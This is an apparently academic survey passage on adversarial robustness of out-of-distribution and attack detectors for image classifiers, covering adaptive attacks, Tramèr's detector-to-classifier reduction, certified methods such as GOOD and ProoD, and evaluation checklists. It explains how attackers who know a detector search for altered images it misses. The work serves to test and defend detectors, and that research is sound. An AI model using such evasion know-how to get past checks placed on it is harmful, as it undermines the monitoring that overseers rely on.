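A perfect OOD detector flags the inputs in the last two rows, so it accepts 40 errors and rejects 105 right answers. Suppose another detector, designed to catch errors, accepts 50 errors and rejects 60 right answers. If an accepted error counts ten times as much as a rejected right answer, the OOD detector is better, with a weighted total of 505 against 560. If it counts only twice as much, the totals are 185 and 160, and the other detector is better. The OOD detector's AUROC for separating ordinary from foreign inputs would be a perfect 1 in both cases.

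The risk-coverage curve that Jaeger and colleagues recommend comes close to such a test, because a detector that rejects right answers in place of wrong ones leaves more errors among the inputs it accepts. But it averages over all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use, and they agree that a particular operating point may suit some applications better. They also suggest leaving out ordinary errors when measuring performance on new classes, because those errors obscure the result. Reporting each row of the table separately would serve the same purpose.

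For ABC and PRO, the most informative inputs would be images from new classes whose labels stay the same under every sampled change, and normal images whose labels are correct but unstable. If many foreign inputs are of the first kind, a stable label is a poor sign that an input is safe, however well a detector does on average. Li and colleagues' stronger claim, that the classifier lacks the necessary information altogether, needs a different experiment, with an oracle that has access to every layer and is not limited to linear boundaries. If that oracle also fails on new images from the same foreign classes, its errors would be much better evidence of a limit that no score computed from the network can overcome.

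## Can detection hold against someone who knows the detector?

The previous section covered inputs that are out-of-distribution or difficult by chance. An attacker who knows the detector can deliberately search for an input that it accepts. Researchers call an attack designed with this knowledge adaptive.

Suppose 1,000 small changes to a photograph would each give it a wrong label, and a detector flags 990 of the altered copies. An attacker who ignores the detector and picks one of these changes at random fails 99% of the time. An attacker who can compute the detection score can pick one of the ten that the detector misses. A detection rate measured on the first attacker is therefore little help in predicting how the detector will do against the second, who needs only one change that goes undetected. Tramèr (2021) points out in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying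 Them* that re-evaluations with stronger attacks have overturned the claims made for many published detectors.

### The reply from ABC's authors

Jha and colleagues tested ABC only on standard attacks, which are designed to change the label without regard to the ABC score. The low scores they found on attacked images are therefore weak evidence of how well ABC would detect attacks by someone who knows how it works.

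They acknowledge that an attacker could manipulate the attributions, along with ABC and other confidence measures. They reply that attacking the model and its confidence measure together is harder, but they offer no experiment or proof.

The reply must be true in the sense that defeating both the classifier and ABC can't be easier than defeating the classifier alone, since any altered image that does the former also does the latter. How much protection ABC adds depends on how much harder the joint attack is. If changes of a given size defeat the classifier on 98% of images, ABC adds almost no protection when they defeat the pair on 95%, but a great deal when they defeat the pair on only 20%. The comparison also needs a fixed threshold, because a stricter one would stop more attacks but raise more false alarms.

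A failed joint attack would not show that the detector is robust, because the attack itself might be poor. ABC's score is a count of labels, and a slight change to a pixel usually doesn't affect it, so a gradient-based attack has little gradient to follow. *Learning to Verify* (2026) warns that attacks which cannot optimise through a defence may make it look more robust than it is.

Some altered images provably keep their wrong label throughout a surrounding ball. Random noise would seldom reveal them, which gives some reason to doubt the reply. But ABC sets whole pixels to their baseline value, which can move a copy of the image outside the ball, so these images do not refute the reply.

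### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr studied the problem theoretically, treating the classifier and detector as one system that either labels an input or rejects it. The system is robust on an image at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels the unaltered image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels each altered copy within that distance. Rejecting the unaltered image counts as a failure, so a system that rejects everything is not robust on any image.

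His theorem turns such a system into a classifier that never rejects and is robust to changes of size $\epsilon/2$ on at least the same share of images. The classifier works in two steps:

1. Run the system on the input. If it accepts the input, return its label.
2. If it rejects the input, search all the points within $\epsilon/2$ for one that it accepts, and return the label of that point.

The proof is short. Let $x$ be an image on which the system is robust, and $\hat x$ a copy that an attacker has moved by at most $\epsilon/2$. If the system accepts $\hat x$, the label is right, because $\hat x$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If it rejects $\hat x$, the search always finds something, because $x$ itself is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and the system accepts $x$. Let $x'$ be any accepted point that the search finds. By the triangle inequality,

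$$d(x, x') \;\le\; d(x, \hat x) + d(\hat x, x') \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} \;=\; \epsilon$$

The system labels every accepted point within $\epsilon$ of $x$ correctly, so the label of $x'$ is right.

Suppose the original image is at 0 on a number line, its label is "cat", and the system is robust up to a distance of 8. If an attacker moves the image to 4 and the system rejects it, the classifier searches from 0 to 8. It will find at least one accepted point, the original image at 0, and every accepted point in that range has the label "cat".

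Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender transmits every bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because the result is not a valid message, but it can correct only one.

The new classifier is far too slow to use, because its second step has to search a space with thousands of dimensions for a point that a neural network accepts, and no known method does this reliably. The theorem is still useful for checking claims about detectors. Anyone who claims that a detector withstands all changes up to $\epsilon$ is also implicitly claiming to have a slow classifier that withstands all changes up to $\epsilon/2$.

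Whether that is suspicious depends on what limits robust classifiers. The slow classifier uses the same trained network, so it needs more computation for each input but no extra training data. Tramèr argues that robust classifiers are limited by a lack of data. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% accuracy on attacked training images, yet the resulting networks do much worse on attacked test images. He knows of no way to gain robustness from extra computation alone, but he does not prove that there is none.

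### What an ideal neighbourhood test could achieve

Tramèr also proves the converse by building a detector from a classifier that is robust to changes of size $\epsilon/2$. The detector rejects an input if the classifier gives any point within $\epsilon/2$ of it a different label. If an attacker moves an image by up to $\epsilon$ and the detector accepts the result, the midpoint between the original and altered images is within $\epsilon/2$ of both. The classifier labels the midpoint correctly because it is robust around the original, and it gives the altered image the same label because the detector accepted that image, so the accepted label is right.

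This test is the strictest form of conformance, because it requires every neighbour to agree. It can make a system robust to changes twice as large as the classifier alone withstands, but only on images where the classifier is already robust to the smaller changes. It may also reject unaltered images on which the classifier is not robust. In 2021, the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without extra data was robust on about 79% of images when each pixel could change by 4/255. A perfect neighbourhood test would make the system robust on that 79% at 8/255, but could reject up to 21% of unaltered images. The guarantee requires an exhaustive search, so it does not apply to ABC or PRO.

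### Reading published claims again

Tramèr applied his check to 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only error rates, he estimated the claimed robust accuracy as at least

$$1 - (\text{false alarms} + \text{missed attacks} + \text{ordinary errors})$$

For example, Raghuram and colleagues reported about 5% ordinary errors, at most 19% missed attacks and at most 20% false alarms on CIFAR-10. Subtracting all three from 100% gives a claim of at least 56%. The table shows five detectors from earlier sections. The size of a change is either the largest change to any pixel or the Euclidean length of the whole change.

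| Detector and dataset | Size of change | Claimed robust accuracy (%) | Best classifier at half that size (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, CIFAR-10 | 20/255 per pixel | at least 81 | 59 |
| Nearest-neighbour counts, CIFAR-10 | length 4.0 | at least 56 | 10 |
| Feature squeezing, ImageNet | length 1.0 | at least 67 | 54 |
| Noise test of Roth and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | at least 66 | 79 |
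| Attribution masking, ImageNet | 2/255 per pixel | at least 30 | 55 |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claim implied a classifier more robust than any known at the time. The exceptions were the noise test and the masking method that preceded ABC. Masking was probably an exception partly because it raised so many false alarms, which the formula subtracts. Tramèr did not assess ABC, although a reader could estimate its false alarms and missed attacks at any threshold from the plots in its paper.

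A claim can pass the check and still be false. The noise test passed because its claimed accuracy was below the best classifier's, but later attacks exposed flaws in it. A paper can also fail the check with correct measurements, because most of the papers measured detection of particular attacks and Tramèr treated those rates as estimates for the worst possible attack. The table is evidence against the stronger claim that a detector withstands every change of the stated size.

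A detector can do well against an adaptive attack simply because the attack is weak. Raghuram and colleagues designed an adaptive attack against their own detector and, on MNIST, allowed changes of length 8.9, which is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that much freedom could often replace a 3 with a genuine 8, which no detector could recognise as altered. The detector's good result must therefore reflect a weak attack.

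The reduction requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and patch size does not. If one copy of a photograph has a small sticker in the top left corner and another has one in the bottom right, each copy is one small patch away from the original, but no small patch turns one copy into the other. The theorem therefore does not cover patches, the attacks that attribution masking detected best. It also concerns only altered images of known classes. An image from outside those classes has no correct label to recover, so the theorem does not apply to OOD detection.

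### Certified limits on confidence around foreign images

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, prove an upper limit on a network's softmax confidence for an out-of-distribution image and for every copy within a small distance of it. An attacker who wants a photograph of a chimpanzee to pass as one of the CIFAR-10 classes must raise that confidence. In one example, no change of up to 0.01 per pixel, or about 2.5 of the 255 levels, can raise their network's confidence above 22.7%, where the lowest possible confidence with ten classes is 10%.

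The proof uses interval bound propagation, which gives each pixel a range of possible values and calculates, layer by layer, the range each unit could take. The upper end of a unit's range is calculated from the upper ends of inputs with positive weights and the lower ends of inputs with negative weights. The calculated range always includes every value the unit could take, but it can be too wide. For example, if two units both copy a pixel between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always 0, but the method treats the units separately and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. This excess width builds up with depth, so the method suits shallow networks.

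The last step gives the largest possible lead $u_{kl}$ of each class's logit over each other class's, with $u_{kk}=0$. The confidence can then never exceed

$$\max_k \frac{1}{\sum_{l} e^{-u_{kl}}}$$

With ten classes, if no logit can lead another by more than 1, the limit is $1/(1 + 9e^{-1})$, or 23%.

GOOD, a training method from Bitterwolf and colleagues, teaches the classifier its normal task while lowering the proven limit on its confidence for a large collection of other images. Some of those images show CIFAR-10 classes, so one version, GOOD80, applies the worst-case penalty only to the easiest 80%. The table shows results, in percent, for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with CIFAR-100 as the foreign data. In the last two columns, an attacker may change each pixel of the foreign images by up to 0.01. Outlier exposure trains a network to be unsure about collected outliers but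 doesn't consider attacks.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC, no attack | AUROC under the attacks tried | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1 | 84.3 | 13.0 | 0 |
| Outlier exposure | 90.7 | 92.4 | 11.0 | 0 |
| ACET | 89.3 | 90.7 | 74.5 | 0 |
| GOOD80 | 90.1 | 85.6 | 48.2 | 42.3 |
| GOOD100 | 90.1 | 70.0 | 54.7 | 54.2 |

The true worst case lies between the last two columns. For ACET it could be anywhere from 0 to 74.5%, while for GOOD100 it is known to within half a point. But a guaranteed AUROC of 54.2% is only slightly better than chance, and GOOD100's AUROC on unattacked images is 14 points lower than with ordinary training. The guarantee is much stronger when the foreign images clearly differ from the normal ones. For a network trained on house numbers, GOOD100 guarantees 98.1% against CIFAR-10 images, even with changes of up to 0.03. It guarantees only 3.3% for a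 network trained on handwritten digits and tested against handwritten letters with changes of up to 0.3.

### ProoD: certifying a separate part

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, point out that GOOD limits the whole classifier to shallow networks, which keeps its accuracy well below that of modern ones. Their method, ProoD, leaves the classifier free and certifies only a small second network, the discriminator, which estimates the probability $p(i \mid x)$ that an input is in-distribution. The system combines the two:

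$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, i)\,p(i \mid x) + \frac{1}{K}\big(1 - p(i \mid x)\big)$$

Here $p(y \mid x, i)$ is the classifier's probability for class $y$ and $K$ is the number of classes. If the discriminator thinks the input foreign, the result moves toward equal probabilities for all classes. Even if an attacker drives the classifier's own confidence to 1, the final confidence is at most

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\,\max_{x'} p(i \mid x') + \frac{1}{K}$$

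where $x'$ ranges over all permitted changes. With ten classes and a discriminator that can never exceed 0.3 near some image, the limit is $0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1$, or 37%.

The design also avoids a problem that Hein and colleagues proved for ReLU networks, whose confidence tends to 1 along almost any ray away from the data. Training forces all the weights in the discriminator's last layer to be negative. The ReLU units below that layer never output negative numbers, and some of them grow without limit along almost any such ray, so the discriminator's logit falls without limit. Then $p(i \mid x)$ tends to 0 and the confidence tends to $1/K$. The proof requires at least one of these units to keep changing along the ray, which was true in every case Meinke and colleagues checked.

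The next table uses SVHN as the foreign data for CIFAR-10 networks, again with changes of up to 0.01 per pixel.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, no attack | AUROC under the attacks tried | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.0 | 93.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| ACET | 93.4 | 99.3 | 4.6 | 0 |
| GOOD80 | 87.4 | 90.8 | 76.8 | 43.4 |
| ProoD's discriminator alone | – | 72.6 | 66.4 | 65.6 |
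| ProoD | 95.0 | 98.3 | 54.1 | 53.3 |

ProoD keeps the accuracy of an ordinary network and detects unattacked house numbers better than GOOD does. Its discriminator takes up 11 MB, while GOOD's network takes up 135 MB. ProoD's guarantee is worth having because measured robustness can vary widely between tests. On the same pair of datasets, ACET's AUROC under attack was 88.0% in the 2020 paper and 4.6% in the ProoD paper, though the two papers used different networks, outliers and attacks.

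However, the guarantee is still close to chance. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, it is only 17% to 23% on photographs and house numbers. It reaches 57% to 67% on larger photographs, for a network that recognises nine kinds of animals and has to reject flowers, aircraft and cars. An operator also has to choose one threshold, and Meinke and colleagues report that when the detector accepts 95% of normal images, no method, including theirs, gives a useful guarantee on the share of attacked foreign images that pass. Both methods also need suitable outliers for training, and neither protects images of the known classes.

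### Certified detection of altered images

For altered images of known classes, existing certificates agree with Tramèr's theory. On CIFAR-10, he compares a classifier whose proven robust accuracy is 39% for changes of up to 4/255 per pixel with a detector that reaches 37% at 8/255. When both limits are doubled, the classifier has 33% and the detector 32%. In both comparisons, the detector withstands changes twice as large on nearly the same share of images, as the theory predicts.

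In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) look for certificates, or provable guarantees, that work with an existing classifier. They start from the margin, the gap between the classifier's two largest outputs, which is zero at a boundary between two classes. If the margin can change by at most $M$ per unit of distance, an attacker who crosses a boundary with a total change of $\epsilon$ ends at a margin of at most $M\epsilon$. A detector that rejects every input with a margin of $M\epsilon$ or less therefore catches every successful attack of that size, however the attacker found it.

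Suppose $M$ is 2 and $\epsilon$ is 0.5. The detector must then reject every input with a margin of 1 or less, including normal ones. In this simplest form, the detector accepts exactly the images whose label no permitted change could have altered. It therefore identifies where the classifier is already provably robust, but does not make it robust anywhere else.

For ordinary networks, nobody can compute a useful $M$ that holds everywhere. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues estimate a local value around each input, which reduces false alarms but weakens the guarantee. On a CIFAR-10 network, their detectors rejected every attacked image in the tests, but only 62% to 82% of those rejections had a formal certificate. An attacker who knows how the detector makes its estimate could look for images where the estimate is too low, so the 100% rejection rate is an experimental result, not a guarantee.

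The share of normal images falsely flagged depends on the size of the attacker's change. With a total length of 0.1 on a vision transformer, the detector caught all the attacked images and falsely flagged 3.6% of normal ones. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of that length spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image moves each value by less than a tenth of one of the 255 levels. With a length of 0.5 on the CIFAR-10 network, one of the detectors flagged 93.6% of normal images. Adversarial training of the classifier reduced this to 32.2%, which fits Tramèr's conclusion that good detection depends on a robust classifier.

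A certificate may not guarantee that a detector catches attacks. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) studies a detector that updates itself using the inputs it receives, and certifies limits on false alarms and on contamination of its stored examples. In a stress test, simulated attackers made foreign inputs increasingly similar to normal ones. The certificates held and false alarms stayed at about 5%, but the share of foreign inputs detected fell from 61.5% to 0.4%. Some of that fall is unavoidable, because in the strongest attack the inputs' features had moved 90% of the way to those of a normal example.

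### Recent tests without certificates

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, point out that an attack on an OOD detector can either raise the score of a foreign input so that the detector accepts it, or lower the score of a normal input so that the detector raises a false alarm. They find that ODIN and PRO, which push the score in opposite directions, each resist one kind of attack and remain vulnerable to the other.

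Their own detector, ROSS, adds random noise to the input many times and computes an ordinary detection score for each copy. It takes the median $m$ of these scores and their typical deviation from it, $s$. If $m$ is above a threshold $t$, which 95% of normal images exceed, the final score is

$$t + (m - t)\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{s}\right)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus for stability. If $m$ is below $t$, the final score is just $m$. With $t = 0.6$, $m = 0.8$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, a deviation of 0.05 gives a score of 1.0 and a deviation of 0.01 gives 1.8.

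Stoica and colleagues report that ROSS outperforms earlier methods by up to 40 AUROC points under attack. They attribute this robustness partly to ROSS computing its score without gradients, but that does not stop an attacker from using them. They also show that more noise improves results under strong attacks but worsens them on unaltered images.

*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) measures the classifier and detector together under an adaptive attack. One classifier was robust on 55.88% of images, and the detector caught 73.03% of attacks. If the two failed independently, the combined robust accuracy would be $0.5588 + 0.4412 \times 0.7303$, or 88.1%. The measured figure was 83.08%, so multiplying separate results would have overstated the protection by five percentage points. With a much weaker classifier, adding the detector raised robust accuracy from 6.84% to 77.44%. If the 77.44% figure counts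 false alarms on unaltered images as failures, it implies, by Tramèr's theorem, that a slow classifier could reach 77% robust accuracy against changes half as large. Readers can compare that implied accuracy with the accuracy of the best known classifiers.

### What a sound evaluation reports

*Learning to Verify* asks researchers to attack each detector directly, check that the attacks stay within the permitted size, and report how often they succeed. Together with Tramèr's requests and the results above, this suggests that a report on a detector should give:

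- what the attacker knows, and the kind and size of change allowed
- the attack's success against the classifier alone and against the classifier and detector together, at the same size of change
- the robust accuracy of the whole system, with rejected normal images counted as failures
- results for several different attacks, including some that do not need gradients
- results at larger sizes of change, up to one where the attack ought to succeed every time
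- the best known robust accuracy of a classifier at half the size of change
- for OOD detectors, results for attacks in both directions
- certified results separately from experimental ones, with the false alarm rate beside each

A strong attack on the classifier alone does not test the detector, because it may be designed only to change the label. Keenan and colleagues warn that attackers can imitate normal activations, so detectors based on distances between features need adaptive tests as much as ABC does.

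Testing ABC this way first requires choosing how many samples to draw and how many features to change, because its paper specifies neither number. A result for one choice may not hold for another, since an attack that still works after one pixel is changed may fail after a thousand are.
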